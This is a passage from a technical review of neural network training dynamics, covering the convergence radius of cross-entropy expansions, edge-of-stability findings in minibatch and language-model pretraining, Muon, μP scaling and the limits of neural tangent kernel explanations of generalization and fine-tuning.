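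Each extra term gained less than the one before, with gains of 20.3, 7.7 and 2.5 percentage points in the smallest network. If the gains kept shrinking at that rate, all the remaining terms together would add little more than one point, leaving the expansion more than eight points short. Three gains are too few for a reliable extrapolation, and Bai and colleagues leave open what happens with infinitely many terms. But a Taylor series can fail to converge beyond some distance from its reference point, and adding more terms would not fix that.

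Cross-entropy has such a limit. With two classes, the loss on one example is log(1 + eˣ), where x is the wrong class's score minus the right one's. Around x = 0 the series begins

log 2 + x/2 + x²/8 − x⁴/192 + x⁶/2880 − …

| Highest power kept | x = 2 | x = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.193 | 6.318 |
| 4 | 2.110 | 3.063 |
| 6 | 2.132 | 8.488 |
| 8 | 2.125 | −1.805 |
| True value | 2.127 | 5.007 |

Each new term in the Taylor series of log(1 + eˣ) about 0 brings the sum closer to the true value at x = 2 but further from it at x = 5, even though the function is smooth there. A Taylor series converges only out to the distance of the nearest singularity in the complex plane. Here that distance is π, because e^(iπ) = −1, so 1 + eˣ is zero at x = iπ and its logarithm has a singularity there.

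Sao (2026), in *Ghosts of Softmax*, turns this into a bound on the length of a training step. Suppose the weights move a distance τ in some direction, and the score of class k changes at a constant rate aₖ along the way, starting from zₖ. The part of the loss that can cause trouble is

log Σₖ exp(zₖ + aₖτ)

With two classes whose scores start δ apart, the series in τ converges for steps shorter than √(δ² + π²)/Δ, where Δ is the difference between the two rates. With more classes, Δ is the largest rate minus the smallest, and the series converges at least up to π/Δ. The proof of this bound treats each term of the sum, for complex τ, as an arrow in the plane. When |τ| < π/Δ, the directions of all the arrows lie within less than half a turn of one another, so the arrows cannot sum to zero.

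A step satisfies the bound if it changes the difference between any two scores, on any training example, by less than π, so the most sensitive example sets the limit. This differs from the stability limit 2/η, which depends only on curvature. For an example that the network classifies correctly with a score difference of 10, the loss and curvature are both about 0.00005, so the quadratic approximation is almost flat. If a step lowers that difference by 15, the quadratic predicts a loss of 0.006, but the true loss is 5.007.

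Sao trained six small networks to convergence and then took a single step of varying length. No network lost accuracy when the step was shorter than the bound, and failures began at one to ten times the bound. In another test, a ResNet-18 trained for ten epochs on CIFAR-10 reached 85.3% accuracy when every step was as long as the bound allowed, compared with 82.6% for the best fixed learning rate. Accuracy was 84.4% with steps twice as long and 72.1% with steps four times as long. The comparison included only four fixed rates, none between 0.01 and 0.1, and no decay schedules, so it is weak evidence that the bound sets better step sizes than ordinary tuning.

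The experiments also don't show that steps fail because the expansion stops converging. A step that changes score differences by several units can flip many predictions, which would make it risky even if the expansion converged. In Sao's most quantitative test, dividing all the scores by a constant T raises the failure threshold in proportion to T, as the theory predicts. But any rule that limits how much the scores change would give the same result. An appendix to the paper derives a limit of the same form, proportional to 1/Δ, without using complex numbers.

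Sao also acknowledges that the bound applies to a single step and assumes that the scores change linearly over that step. The networks were small, and most had ten classes. Language models choose among tens of thousands of tokens, which makes Δ larger and the bound tighter. Sao does not know whether these models routinely exceed the bound without harm.

The quadratic of Meterez and colleagues differs from the linearized network only in replacing cross-entropy with its second-order expansion, so the higher-order terms of cross-entropy must be why the quadratic has a shorter window in the language model. Meterez and colleagues leave the cause to future work. One possible explanation is that the score differences move past this limit of π, but that is an inference. A quadratic can also become inaccurate well within the radius. At x = 2 it is off by 0.07, which is a lot if the real loss has fallen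 by only a few hundredths since the checkpoint. Instability could also shorten the window, because cross-entropy's slope with respect to the scores is bounded, while a quadratic's slope keeps growing with distance and can make a run diverge. Recording how far the score differences move within each window would show which explanation is right.

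## Whether language-model pretraining runs at its stability limit

Meterez and colleagues suspect that their local expansions fail under a constant learning rate because such runs stay at the edge of stability. But that edge, a sharpness of 2/η, is defined for full-batch training, and Cohen and colleagues left open how to define stability for minibatches. As one sign of a limit, they found that at some points in a minibatch run, the next step would raise the training loss on average, while a step with a smaller learning rate or a larger batch would consistently lower it.

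### Stability when curvature varies between batches

On a quadratic loss with its minimum at θ*, a step on a minibatch with Hessian H_B changes the distance from the minimum as follows:

θ − θ* ← (I − ηH_B)(θ − θ*) − ηξ

Here ξ is the minibatch's gradient at θ*. It adds noise whose size does not depend on θ, so it raises the noise floor but cannot make a run diverge. Divergence depends on the matrix I − ηH_B, which is random because every batch has its own Hessian. The noisy quadratic model that predicts the effects of batch size omits this randomness by giving every batch the same Hessian.

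With a single direction, let the curvature of a batch of size B have mean h and variance s²/B. If ξ is ignored, each step multiplies the average squared distance by

E[(1 − ηh_B)²] = (1 − ηh)² + η²s²/B

which is below 1 only if

η(h + s²/(hB)) < 2

For large batches, this is the familiar condition η < 2/h. For small batches, the second term dominates, and the ratio η/B must stay below 2h/s². With h = 1 and s² = 9, the largest stable learning rate is 0.2 at a batch size of 1, 1.0 at 9 and 1.83 at 100. In a network, the limits on η and η/B may come from different directions. Meterez and colleagues cite a 2024 theorem by Rotem Mulayoff and Tomer Michaeli that lowering either η or η/B while holding the other fixed keeps a stable setting stable.

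This criterion is mean-square stability. It averages over all possible runs, so a few extreme ones can determine the result. Meterez and colleagues illustrate this with two losses, ½θ² and (3/2)θ², one of which is drawn at random for each step. With η = 1, the step multiplies θ by 0 or by −2, each with probability ½. If θ starts at 1, only one run in 1,024 is nonzero after ten steps, but in that run θ is 1,024. The mean square over all runs is therefore 1,024, and it doubles at every step, although nearly every run has already reached the minimum exactly. Lyapunov stability instead describes the typical run by averaging the logarithm of the distance from the minimum, and by that criterion the example is stable.

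The two criteria also differ at more ordinary learning rates. With η = 0.9, the multipliers are 0.1 and −1.7. Their mean square is 1.45, so the average squared distance grows, but one step with each multiplier scales θ by −0.17, so a typical run converges. In this example, mean-square stability fails at η = 0.8, while typical runs converge at any η below 1.33. Full-batch gradient descent uses the average curvature of 2 and fails at η = 1, so typical minibatch runs can converge at higher learning rates than full-batch runs.

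### Batch sharpness

Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, looked for a measure of curvature that settles at 2/η in minibatch training. They define batch sharpness as

E[g_Bᵀ H_B g_B] / E[‖g_B‖²]

where g_B and H_B are the gradient and Hessian of the same minibatch. It measures how steeply the loss on each batch curves along that batch's own gradient. To second order, a step changes the loss on the batch that produced it by −η‖g_B‖² + ½η² g_BᵀH_B g_B. When batch sharpness passes 2/η, the average step therefore starts to raise the loss on its own batch.

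In image classifiers trained with squared error, batch sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed near that value at every batch size tested. The full-batch sharpness levelled off at a lower value, and this value was lower for smaller batches.

Finding a quantity close to 2/η is weak evidence that training is at a stability limit, because some quantities reach that value regardless of stability. Once noise has stopped the loss from falling on average, η‖g‖² must equal ½η² E[g_BᵀHg_B], where g and H are the full-dataset gradient and Hessian and g_B is the minibatch gradient. The ratio E[g_BᵀHg_B]/‖g‖² is then 2/η, however flat the landscape is. Andreyev and Beneventano point this out and rely on interventions instead. When they raised the learning rate or reduced the batch size partway through a run, the loss spiked only if batch sharpness had already reached 2/η. The full-batch sharpness was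 below 2/η both before and after the change, so it could not have been used to predict the spike. They also trained with Gaussian noise added to full-batch gradients, so that the Hessian did not vary with the minibatch. This noise did not hold the sharpness down as minibatches do.

Batch sharpness still does not give the exact limit. In the two-loss example it is (1³ + 3³)/(1² + 3²) = 2.8, so it reaches 2/η at η = 0.71, a little before mean-square stability fails at 0.8. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) also reports batch sharpness near 2/η at three batch sizes, but its figures barely distinguish batch sharpness from full-batch sharpness. At a batch size of 100, where 2/η was 200, batch sharpness was about 183 and full-batch sharpness about 200. Andreyev and Beneventano tested only image classifiers and used neither momentum nor Adam, so their results don't show whether language models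 behave the same way.

### Testing language models by simulation

For *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026), Yuhang Cai and colleagues trained transformers of 43 to 787 million parameters with AdamW and examined over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 runs. At each checkpoint they froze Adam's per-weight step sizes, replaced the loss on every new minibatch with its quadratic expansion, and continued training on the quadratics at several learning rates. If the real learning rate is close to the stability limit, this simulated training should diverge at a slightly higher rate and stay bounded at a slightly lower one.

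Cai and colleagues use "edge of convexity" for checkpoints where the Hessian has negative eigenvalues, but none larger in magnitude than a tenth of the largest positive one. Even that much negative curvature makes training on the quadratic approximation diverge, whatever the learning rate. For example, the largest eigenvalue of the preconditioned Hessian might be at Adam's full-batch stability limit of 38/η while another is −3.8/η. With the usual momentum of 0.9, the displacement along the negative eigenvalue's direction would then grow by a factor of about 1.8 per step, or more than 90,000 in 20 steps.

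To isolate the limit on the learning rate, they added a penalty on displacement that raises every eigenvalue by the magnitude of the most negative one. If that magnitude is a tenth of the largest eigenvalue, the penalty lowers the estimated limit by about 9%. They simulated 50 steps for the smallest model and 25 for the others, using the same sequence of batches at every learning rate. They counted a simulation as exploded once the displacement reached 100,000, and a checkpoint as at the edge if the lowest learning rate that exploded was within 10% of the one used in training.

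The three larger models were each trained at eight peak learning rates, and ten checkpoints from the constant-rate phase of each run were tested. At the three lowest peak rates, 17 to 19 of the 30 checkpoints for each model were at the edge. At the three highest, only 12 of the 90 checkpoints across all three models were at the edge, and most of the others were beyond the limit. At a peak rate of 0.04, the estimated limit averaged about a tenth of the actual learning rate. These runs still finished, with a higher final loss. But for the 787-million-parameter model, at least four of the ten checkpoints were beyond the limit even at the peak rate that performed best, so learning rates above the local quadratic's limit can still be useful.

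Lowering the learning rate moves training away from the edge. In one set of runs with the smallest model, the rate dropped abruptly from 0.002 to 60%, 45% or 30% of that value. Eight of nine checkpoints were at the edge before the drop, and none were afterwards. If the curvature had stayed the same, the ratio of the stability limit to the new rate would have been about 1.7 after the drop to 60% and 2.2 after the drop to 45%. The median ratios were 1.3 and 1.4, so the curvature had risen enough to bring training part of the way back to the edge. After smaller drops from higher rates, some runs returned to the edge completely. When the rate dropped from 0.008 to 70% of that value, 26 of 36 later checkpoints were at the edge.

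Batch size also affected whether training ran near the edge. With batches of 512 or 1,024 sequences, the smallest model stayed near the edge for most of the constant-rate phase. With batches of 256, no learning rate in the tested range made the simulation diverge after step 3,600. Across five text datasets, the batch size at which the edge appeared was correlated with the critical batch size, defined here as the largest batch that keeps the final loss within 0.3% of the best. The correlation was 0.95, but it rests on five points, and both batch sizes for each dataset come from the same training runs.

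### Varying the learning rate and batch size together

Meterez and colleagues studied the same question with a different quadratic and much longer simulations. They used the Gauss-Newton matrix, which needs no such penalty, and again froze Adam's per-weight step sizes. From each checkpoint, they multiplied the learning rate and the batch size by ¼, ½, 1, 2 and 4 in every combination, omitting batches smaller than one sequence. They trained on the quadratic for a tenth of the full run's tokens, or until the loss reached 100, and repeated each setting with ten shufflings of the data.

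Varying the learning rate η and the batch size B shows what causes an instability. A larger batch does not help if the curvature of the average loss is too high for the learning rate, but if variation between batches is the cause, stability depends on the ratio η/B. For models trained with batches of 1 and 64 sequences, the boundary between stable and unstable settings followed a line of constant η/B, so these runs were near a stochastic edge of stability. At 1,024 sequences, the boundary was a fixed learning rate, as in full-batch training. Halving the learning rate gave a stable run in every case, and Meterez and colleagues conclude that most of training takes place within a factor of 2 of the limit at all three batch sizes. With a constant learning rate and batches of 1,024, training was near both the stochastic and the full-batch limits.

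In some cases, halving both the learning rate η and the batch size B made a stable setting unstable. A mean-square stable setting would have stayed stable, because halving both lowers η and leaves η/B unchanged. Meterez and colleagues infer that parts of training are stable only in the typical-case sense, as in the example with multipliers 0 and −2.

The small-batch result in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* appears to contradict that of Cai and colleagues. In response to an earlier workshop version, which covered models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, Cai and colleagues object that a simulation with a fixed number of steps processes too few tokens when batches are small. At a batch size of 64, they ran their own simulations for about 4,600 steps rather than 50.

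A rough calculation supports the objection. A displacement must grow by 26% per step to increase 100,000-fold in 50 steps. With momentum of 0.9, a learning rate 2% above the full-batch limit produces that much growth, so 50 steps are enough to detect a full-batch instability. Instabilities caused by variation between batches can grow far more slowly. In the one-direction formula, a learning rate at twice the stochastic limit multiplies the mean square by 1 + 2ηh per step. If ηh is 0.01, the distance takes nearly 1,200 steps to grow 100,000-fold. The October 2026 version of Cai and colleagues' paper still uses 25 or 50 steps, so its small-batch runs may well have been near a stochastic limit that the test could not detect.

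The two groups also define being near the edge differently. Cai and colleagues require the limit to be within 10% of the learning rate, whereas the grid of Meterez and colleagues moves in factors of 2. A run whose limit is 1.4 times its learning rate is off the edge by the 10% definition but within a factor of 2 of the edge. The groups agree about learning-rate decay, because the cosine runs of Meterez and colleagues also left the edge as the rate fell.

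Both groups had to discard some data to get usable results. When a token has not appeared for many steps, Adam's running average of squared gradients for its embedding decays toward zero. If the token reappears after the optimizer's averages have been frozen, every step divides its gradient by that tiny number, whereas ordinary Adam would update the average. Meterez and colleagues removed the 1% of sequences with the largest preconditioned curvature. Without this filter, nearly every setting diverged after a single spike. Cai and colleagues dropped about 6% of their test sequences because they contained rare tokens or bursts of uncommon ones. The measured distance to the stability limit therefore depends partly on which sequences each group removed.

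### How large the negative curvature is

A second disagreement is about how large the preconditioned Hessian's negative eigenvalues are relative to its positive ones. Cai and colleagues report that after warmup the most negative eigenvalue is at most a tenth the size of the largest positive one. At the three lowest peak learning rates in their sweep, this held for 26 or 27 of 30 checkpoints per model. Meterez and colleagues found negative eigenvalues as large in magnitude as the positive ones at a batch size of 64, and significantly larger at 1,024.

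Model size and batch size do not explain the gap. Cai and colleagues trained models both smaller and larger than the 150-million-parameter transformer of Meterez and colleagues, and used batches of 512 to 1,536 sequences for their three larger models. Both groups used sequences of 1,024 tokens and vocabularies of 8,192. The table lists differences that could matter.

| | Cai and colleagues | Meterez and colleagues |
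|---|---|---|
| Memory of Adam's squared-gradient average | About 20 steps | About 1% of training so far, and at least 20 steps |
| Estimator | Repeated multiplication by Hessians of fresh minibatches | Lanczos on a fixed sample of 10 million tokens |
| Starting vector | Adam's momentum | Random |
| Rare tokens in the test data | Filtered out | Filter described only for the stability grid |
| Weight decay in training | 0.1 | None |

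The most negative eigenvalue is hard to estimate from a sample. Suppose one minibatch has curvatures of 1 and −1 along two directions, and another has −1 and 1. Each has a minimum eigenvalue of −1, but their average has no negative curvature. A sample's minimum eigenvalue is, on average, at or below the true one. Cai and colleagues ran Lanczos on ten minibatches at one checkpoint and found that the directions of greatest positive curvature agreed well across minibatches, while those of greatest negative curvature were nearly perpendicular to one another.

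To avoid this bias, they repeatedly multiply a vector by I − γ(A + cI), where A is the preconditioned Hessian of a fresh minibatch plus a small weight-decay term, γ is a small step size and c is a trial shift. Because each multiplication uses a new minibatch, sampling errors tend to average out. If the vector keeps growing, the true minimum eigenvalue is below −c. They locate the eigenvalue by binary search over c.

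Meterez and colleagues used a far larger sample than one minibatch, which reduces the bias but may not remove it. Their check against 100 million tokens used the Gauss-Newton matrix, which has no negative eigenvalues, so it doesn't show that 10 million tokens are enough to estimate the negative end of the Hessian's spectrum.

Cai and colleagues' method could err the other way. It finds a negative direction only if the starting vector has a component along it, and they start from the momentum. A long-inactive neuron receives almost no gradient, so the momentum has almost no component along its weights. But fifty or a hundred multiplications can greatly amplify even a small component, so the method would miss a large eigenvalue only if that component were extremely small.

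Such neurons are also the suspected cause of the large eigenvalues. Meterez and colleagues found that the directions of most negative curvature lay almost entirely in the first layer of the transformer's feed-forward blocks. They suggest that some neurons there are nearly dead, meaning they are hardly ever active. Adam's running average of squared gradients for their weights then shrinks, and dividing by its square root inflates the curvature. At Cai and colleagues' setting, the average shrinks by 5% per step when there is no gradient, so after 200 such steps the curvature is inflated about 170-fold.

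The two-weight network from earlier shows why the inflated curvature could be negative. At u = v = 0, both gradients and the Gauss-Newton matrix are zero, but the Hessian has eigenvalues of 1 and −1, which come entirely from the error-weighted term. A nearly dead neuron may similarly have hardly any Gauss-Newton curvature to offset the negative part.

If this explanation is right, the rare-token filter is a likely reason for the disagreement, since it would also remove many of the sequences that activate such neurons. The difference in the optimizers' memory is a less likely reason. Cai and colleagues used the shorter memory, which should have given them the larger negative eigenvalues because a silent neuron's gradients fade sooner from Adam's running averages. The learning rate could also contribute, because some of their checkpoints had ratios above 0.7 at very high peak rates. Running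 both estimators on the same checkpoint, with and without the filter, would separate these explanations, but nobody has done this yet.

The source of the large negative eigenvalues matters for the quadratic model because the Gauss-Newton matrix leaves them out. If they come from a few neurons whose curvature is inflated by Adam's frozen step sizes, the matrix omits mostly an artefact of the freezing. If they are widespread, it omits a large part of the curvature that Adam encounters.

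### A cheaper measure for larger models

Hessian-vector products are awkward to compute for large models, partly because the fast attention code these models use often doesn't support second derivatives. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, avoid them. They take the optimizer's current update direction and find the smallest learning rate η_c at which a step in that direction would raise the loss. They double or halve a trial rate until they bracket η_c, then narrow the bracket, which usually takes five or six evaluations of the loss. They define the critical sharpness as 2/η_c.

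On a quadratic loss, under plain gradient descent, the critical sharpness is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, weighted by the share of the squared gradient norm along each eigenvector. It therefore never exceeds the sharpness, and equals it only if the gradient lies along the top eigenvector. On other losses, it also reflects higher-order terms. In the two-weight network at u = v = 1.5, the gradient lies exactly along the top eigenvector, where the curvature is 5.75. But a gradient step does not raise the loss until the learning rate η exceeds 1.6, so the critical sharpness is only 2/1.6 = 1.25. In small image classifiers, Kalra and colleagues found that the critical sharpness stayed close to its quadratic approximation throughout training.

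In small transformers trained with AdamW, the critical sharpness followed the largest eigenvalue of the preconditioned Hessian. Both fell during warmup, levelled off while the learning rate was constant and rose again as it decayed. The critical sharpness stayed somewhat below the theoretical limit. Kalra and colleagues then measured the critical sharpness in public checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter language model OLMo-2. It dropped early in training, then rose through the rest of the 4-trillion-token pretraining run and another 50 billion tokens of specialized training.

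This is the largest model in which anyone has reported progressive sharpening. The learning rate was falling for nearly all of that time, so the stability limit was rising. The increase in curvature is expected if curvature keeps moving toward the rising limit, but the increase alone does not show how close the model was to that limit.

The same search can measure how training on one dataset affects the loss on another. To measure relative critical sharpness, one computes an update direction from fine-tuning data and finds the smallest learning rate at which a step in that direction raises the pretraining loss. Kalra and colleagues did this for OLMo-2 with mixtures of mathematics and ordinary pretraining text. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, the relative sharpness of the pretraining loss was ten times that of the other tasks they tested, so a much smaller step was enough to raise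 it. The tasks' sharpness curves crossed at about 70% pretraining text, the mixture that allowed the largest step before any task got worse.

They then trained the model on different mixtures for a billion tokens. The best compromise between scores on a mathematics test and a general-knowledge test came with about 60% pretraining text, reasonably close to the prediction. The mathematics score alone was highest with little pretraining text and a high learning rate, where the step was long enough to raise the pretraining loss. It is a little surprising that a measurement of one step predicted the best mixture this well, since the curvature could change over a billion tokens.

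### Muon

Muon changes what a stability limit means. It replaces each gradient matrix with one whose nonzero singular values are all approximately 1, so the step does not shrink when the gradient does. With a single weight, only the sign of the gradient remains, and every step has length η. On the quadratic ½ax², training then cannot diverge, whatever the curvature a, and ends up jumping between two points η apart on either side of the minimum.

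When plain gradient descent runs on a one-weight quadratic with a curvature of 2/η, each step leaves the loss unchanged and exactly reverses the one before, and the run is on the border of divergence. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these three properties still occur together under Muon. The experiments used language models of 22 million to 1 billion parameters, mostly without momentum.

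In four runs with 130 million parameters, the curvature along the update settled at the level where the average step neither raises nor lowers the loss. But successive updates were nearly perpendicular, with median cosines between −0.03 and −0.05, whereas an exact reversal would give −1. With momentum of 0.95, the median cosine was 0.71, and the curvature still hovered around the same level. The runs with 1 billion parameters behaved like the smaller ones without momentum.

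A separate measure, the largest curvature in any direction divided by the size of the gradient, was much higher and approached 2/η. For gradient descent, a similar result would suggest that the curvature had adapted to the learning rate, but for Muon it may not. On the loss ½ax², this measure is 1/|x|, so it equals exactly 2/η when the run jumps between −η/2 and η/2, even though the curvature never changes. Chen and colleagues also prove that, if the gradients do not shrink too fast, the curvature along the update cannot stay a fixed distance below the value at which an update leaves the loss unchanged, because the loss would then fall forever. Reaching that value is therefore also weak evidence of a stability limit.

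Partway through training the 130-million-parameter model, they doubled the learning rate. The average step then raised the loss, but within 1,000 steps the curvature along the update had fallen back to the level at which an average step leaves the loss unchanged. After the usual learning-rate decay, this run ended with a lower validation loss than the run without the doubling.

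## Whether wider models and fine-tuning stay in the linear regime

A linearized network stays accurate if the output gradients change little as the weights move. Current models may meet this condition because they are very wide, and theorems about wide networks imply that the gradients change less as width grows. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a new task, may also move the weights too little to change the gradients much.

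### How scaling decides what width does

A wide network is lazy only if its output is scaled appropriately. In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Yang and Hu (2020) worked out which scalings of the initial weights and learning rate make an infinitely wide network lazy and which let it learn features.

In the widened network with m pairs of weights, we can treat uᵢ as the value of hidden neuron i and vᵢ as the weight that connects it to the output. Suppose the output starts at 0, the target is 1 and the learning rate η is 0.5. Under the NTK parameterization, which divides the sum of the products by √m, one step moves the output from 0 to 1 but changes uᵢ by only 0.5vᵢ/√m. In a wide network, each neuron therefore represents almost the same feature as before.

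Mean-field scaling divides the sum by m instead, and multiplies the learning rate by m so that the output moves as fast as before. Each uᵢ then moves by 0.5vᵢ, however many neurons there are. The output again reaches 1 in one step, but the squared length of its gradient grows by 25%, compared with 0.0025% for 10,000 neurons under the NTK parameterization. Yang and Hu do the calculation with an activation function and get the same dependence on width.

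They then let every layer's multiplier, the spread of its initial weights and the learning rate vary as any power of the width n. Some choices make the outputs diverge as n grows, and others stop the network from learning. For the rest, the last hidden layer changes by order n^(−r), and the network learns features if r is 0 but follows a fixed kernel if r is positive. The proof covers tanh and a smooth version of ReLU, and a number of training steps that doesn't grow with the width.

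No scaling in this family produces an intermediate regime. For example, an infinitely wide network cannot follow a second-order expansion of its output around the initial weights. The catapult effect is consistent with this because the number of steps it takes grows with the logarithm of the width.

Standard scaling, the default in common software, uses one learning rate for all layers. If that rate stays fixed as width grows, the outputs of a wide enough network blow up after a single step. Scaling the rate as 1/n prevents this but makes r = ½, as under the NTK parameterization, so the infinite-width limit is lazy. Real networks with standard scaling need not be lazy, because they have finite width.

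A lazy limit is a poor model of pretraining in particular, because if the features never change, starting a new task from a pretrained network is no better than starting from a random one. Yang and Hu illustrate this with Word2Vec, an early method for learning word representations. In the NTK limit, the representations of American cities and states were essentially random, while in a feature-learning limit the two groups separated.

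### The scaling that large models use

Yang and Hu proposed the maximal update parameterization, or μP, in which every layer changes as much as it can without diverging. For a network of width n, it starts the output weights at a size of about 1/n instead of 1/√n and gives the layers different learning rates. With Adam, the hidden layers' learning rate is a base rate divided by n. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the division into lazy and feature-learning regimes to Adam and similar optimizers. With these optimizers, the lazy regime is a nonlinear version of the kernel regime, in which pretraining is also useless.

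Developers adopted μP because it lets them find the best learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a large one. Under standard scaling, the best learning rate shifts with width and has to be tuned again at each size, as *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) explains. The paper also cites a 2024 analysis by Noci and colleagues in which μP keeps the sharpness consistent across widths. That would help explain why the learning rate transfers, since the sharpness sets its stability limit.

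According to *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), this kind of transfer is widely used for dense models, and researchers have tried it on mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. The companies with the most capable models rarely publish their scaling rules, so it is hard to be sure what they use. In *GQA-μP*, Chickering, Wang and colleagues (2026) derived the rules for grouped-query attention, a memory-saving design common in language models.

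The transfer works mainly early in training unless developers also adjust the weight decay, and *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) shows that the best settings need correction for longer runs. *Don't be lazy* (Hestness and colleagues, 2025) argues that some scalings leave individual layers close to their linearizations as networks get deeper, even when the learning rate transfers. Its alternative, CompleteP, keeps every layer out of this lazy regime and used 12% to 34% less compute than the previous best method.

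Meterez and colleagues measured prediction windows in a transformer that used CompleteP, so the long windows late in training cannot come from the infinite-width NTK limit. Widening such a model further should also not make a linearization around its random initial weights accurate.

### Kernel predictors against trained networks

Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) examined how much a linearization at the initial weights loses in practice. In *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, they compared a convolutional network with its own kernels as the amount of data grew. The task was to tell dogs from horses in synthetic photographs. They used the NTK parameterization and the same optimizer settings throughout, so that all the methods would agree at infinite width.

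In each case the test error fell roughly as a power of the number of training images. The exponent was 0.307 for the network, 0.213 for the infinite-width kernel and 0.185 for the kernel at the network's actual initial weights. A thousand times more data would divide the network's error by about 8.3 and the infinite-width kernel's by only 4.4. This difference in exponents is worse for the linear view than a fixed gap in accuracy, because the network's relative advantage keeps growing with more data.

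The result held across settings. The network's exponent was 0.276 with 16 channels in the first layer and 0.279 with 1,024. It was 0.262 with a learning rate ten times smaller and 0.294 with full-batch training. With a fixed set of 4,000 images, however, the network's error first fell as its width increased, then rose toward that of the infinite-width kernel. The rise was clearer in a digit task, where widths of up to 4,096 were feasible. The theory predicts this pattern under the NTK parameterization, and it means that the best networks were far from the infinite-width limit the theory describes.

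Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021), in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, had already found that the gap depends on the amount of data. They divided the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and trained several networks and their linearizations to tell the groups apart. The two did about equally well on small training sets, but some of the networks did much better on large ones. They also measured how far the weights moved and found that the networks could fit a small training set while staying close to their initial weights, where the linearization is still accurate.

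Linearized networks sometimes outperform the real ones, and they reached much higher accuracy when each image was labelled by the sign of one of the initial kernel's eigenvectors. Among these tasks, the ones that were harder for one kind of model were still harder for the other. So a kernel can rank tasks by difficulty even when it predicts accuracy poorly, and several practical uses of the NTK need only the ranking.

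Both outcomes seem to come from how the kernel changes. In their experiments, the kernel mostly rotated toward the target function, and its alignment with other functions changed much less. This rotation speeds up training because errors shrink faster along eigenvectors with larger eigenvalues. Its effect on new data depends on the task. For the eigenvector labels, a kernel taken from the trained network fitted the training set faster than the initial kernel did, but its test accuracy was much lower, about the same as the trained network's.

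### The kernel after training

One can defend the linear view by choosing a different reference point. In *Properties of the After Kernel*, Long (2021) trained small networks to separate pairs of digits, or cats from dogs, and computed the kernel from the networks' output gradients at various stages of training. Long then used each kernel in a support vector machine, which separates two classes by the widest possible margin.

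For fully connected networks on digits and a convolutional network on cats and dogs, the kernel improved greatly within a few epochs. For a long stretch of training, the support vector machine using the network's kernel was considerably more accurate than the network itself, though the network eventually caught up. Long interprets this to mean that for much of training, the network is in effect fitting a linear model to features it formed much earlier. On the digit tasks, the convolutional network's initial kernel was already good and improved little.

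Long also trained networks at different learning rates, stopping each at the same training loss, and found that larger rates produced better kernels. Proofs about lazy training usually require a small learning rate, so large rates may help partly by taking the network out of the lazy regime.

A kernel taken after training already depends on the training labels through the network's weights, so its success could be partly circular. Vyas and colleagues checked this by fitting the kernel to images the network had not seen, and it performed about as well as the network. They also left out the trained network's outputs, so the kernel predictor had to learn the task again from the network's gradients.

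But no single kernel was enough. From 500 images to about a million, a kernel from a network trained on more images was always better. When the kernel of a network trained on 64,000 images was frozen and fitted to more and more data, its error fell with an exponent of only 0.097. The network had already learned from 64,000 images before its kernel was frozen, which may explain part of the slow improvement, but the kernel still could not reproduce the network's scaling. Finding the right kernel for a larger dataset requires training the network on that dataset.

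Vyas and colleagues also disagree with Fort and colleagues, who saw the kernel's rate of change drop after a few epochs. When Vyas and colleagues plotted the kernel's test error against training time on logarithmic axes, it fell along a straight line from the first half-epoch until the network had nearly fitted its training set. Both descriptions can be right, because a straight line on logarithmic axes means that each doubling of the training time brings the same relative improvement. The relative improvement per step is therefore twenty times smaller at epoch 20 than at epoch 1.

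### Fine-tuning with a few examples

Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights, so the relevant linearization is around weights that already encode useful features. The ratio κ that Chizat and colleagues use to predict lazy training depends partly on the initial error, which may be small for a pretrained model. The two-weight network has κ = 1.5 at u = v = 0.5 and κ = 0.05 at u = v = 0.95. With the weights found by training the linearized network, the original network outputs 1.56 from the first starting point and 1.003 from the second, compared with a target of 1.

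Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, turned this into a theorem. They define kernel behaviour as fine-tuning in which a first-order expansion predicts the change in the output and the output gradients stay about the same as before. They prove that a very wide pretrained model behaves this way if it is stable, able to learn, and already nearly able to solve the new task, meaning that its initial error goes to zero as the width grows.

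Whether a pretrained language model can nearly solve a task before fine-tuning depends on how the task is posed. The older way to fine-tune a model for classification adds an untrained output layer. Prompt-based fine-tuning instead adds text with a gap, such as "It was ___" after a film review, and compares the model's scores for "great" and "terrible". The task then resembles the fill-in-the-blank problems of pretraining, so the error before fine-tuning can be small.

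Malladi and colleagues tested the linear approximation of fine-tuning on RoBERTa-base, a language model with about 125 million parameters, using 14 tasks and 16 or 64 examples per class. With a prompt, a predictor built from the pretrained model's kernel could reach at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance on 12 of the 14 tasks. On one film-review dataset, with 16 examples per class, it scored 88.3%, compared with 89.0% for fine-tuning. Without a prompt, the kernel predictor trailed fine-tuning by up to 16 percentage points on tasks where the gap with a prompt was only 3.

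Eight of the tasks also showed kernel behaviour during fine-tuning, but the criteria were loose. The linearized model had to recover at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, whereas the prediction windows of Meterez and colleagues require agreement within 10%. The gradients counted as unchanged if the average relative change in the kernel's entries was below 2, which seems to let an entry change by more than its own size. Malladi and colleagues set these thresholds by hand and advise readers to look at the underlying numbers.

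Five tasks consistently failed to show kernel behaviour. For sorting questions by type, fine-tuning with 64 examples per class reached 93.2% and the kernel 77.8%. On one of the tasks that test whether one sentence follows from another, the figures were 77.3% and 65.5%. The paper attributes the failures to the prompts, since the prompt for question types was just a colon and some of those for sentence pairs produced ungrammatical text. This explanation fits the theorem but came after the results, and the paper describes the sentence-pair results as a deeper mystery.

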